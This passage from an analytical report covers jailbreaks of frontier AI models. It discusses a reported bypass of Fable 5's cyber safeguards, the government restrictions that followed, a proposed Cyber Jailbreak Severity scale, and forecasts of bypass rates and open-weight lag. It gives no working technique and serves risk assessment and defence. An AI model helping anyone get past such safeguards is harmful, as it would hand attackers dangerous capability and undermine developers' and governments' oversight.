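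The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks the technique, though it also raises more false alarms in routine coding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

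The security expert Bruce Schneier was less forgiving. Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version, but Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that its "restriction was bypassed within days." He is right by the usual definition of a jailbreak, and a tester would have recorded a success.

In terms of the formula, Anthropic argues that *H* was zero, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence of this for the reported vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence for the technique, because easy flaws in one codebase don't show what Fable 5 would have found in a harder one. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. It says that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards thought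 both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's wide safety margin, which blocks some requests that are probably harmless, also makes jailbreak counts harder to interpret. A jailbreak that unlocks only those requests counts as a break but gives an attacker little of use. A developer that widens its margin may therefore record more breaks even though the jailbreaks yield nothing more dangerous.

#### A scale for severity

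Anthropic responded with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
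- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower, for example raising it if there is no quick fix. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak described there would presumably get CJS-0.

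A count of breaks weighted by capability gain would be far more useful to a forecaster than a plain success rate. But capability gain is measured against whatever other tools are available, so the score for the same break can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

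Scoring a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix it, but it could mislead anyone who plots severity over time. As open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks of closed models will score zero. Average severity would then fall because dangerous help had become easy to get elsewhere. A forecaster should separately track what an attacker can do without any jailbreak.

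### What a forecaster can extrapolate

The safest prediction is that skilled attackers will keep finding ways past every leading model for at least the next year. By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find one for the latest models eventually. However, this is weak evidence of how many people will cause harm.

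The chance of a bypass is much harder to project. For a closed product, a measured rate stays reliable for about a month. Clymer and colleagues use that horizon, though they chose it to approximate a developer's reaction time. SecureBio's results are consistent with this, since Grok 4.7's refusal score fell by more than eight points in about a month. For a downloaded open-weight model, the rate can only stay the same or rise as attackers improve.

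We can reasonably expect today's ordinary frontier hacking skills to become available without safeguards in four to seven months. At the same lag, an open-weight model matching the April 2026 jump would have arrived between August and November. Kimi K3's July results suggest treating that window as the early end of the range.

Forecasters looking more than one model generation ahead can rely on little more than the ranking of developers. Extending AISI's 40-fold rise in expert effort into 2027 would mean extrapolating from a single pair of systems. No published success rate supports a forecast of the number of attacks or deaths.

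Several observations should change these forecasts:

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak for a leading model is public and still works a month later | Put the chance of a bypass near 100%, whatever the model scores in tests |
| The open-weight lag on cyber tasks drops below four months, or grows past seven | Shorten or lengthen the buffer to match |
| Current attackers do worse against current models on a repeated test with a fixed judge | Lower the chance of a bypass, but only for the developers tested |
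| Weaker developers adopt the leaders' defences | Give the weakest-model argument less weight among closed models |
| Controlled trials show that AI helps novices finish the physical work as well as the plan | Raise the estimate of help per bypass in biology |
| Assessors rate more jailbreaks at CJS-3 or CJS-4 | Raise the estimate of harm even if the success rate is falling |
| Investigators trace more real attacks to jailbroken models | Raise the estimated number of people who try |

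Better monitoring uncovers more attacks, so incident counts can rise even when misuse does not. Anthropic, for example, now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks. If reported misuse rises after a change like that, a forecaster should first check whether the attacks are new or the company couldn't detect them before.
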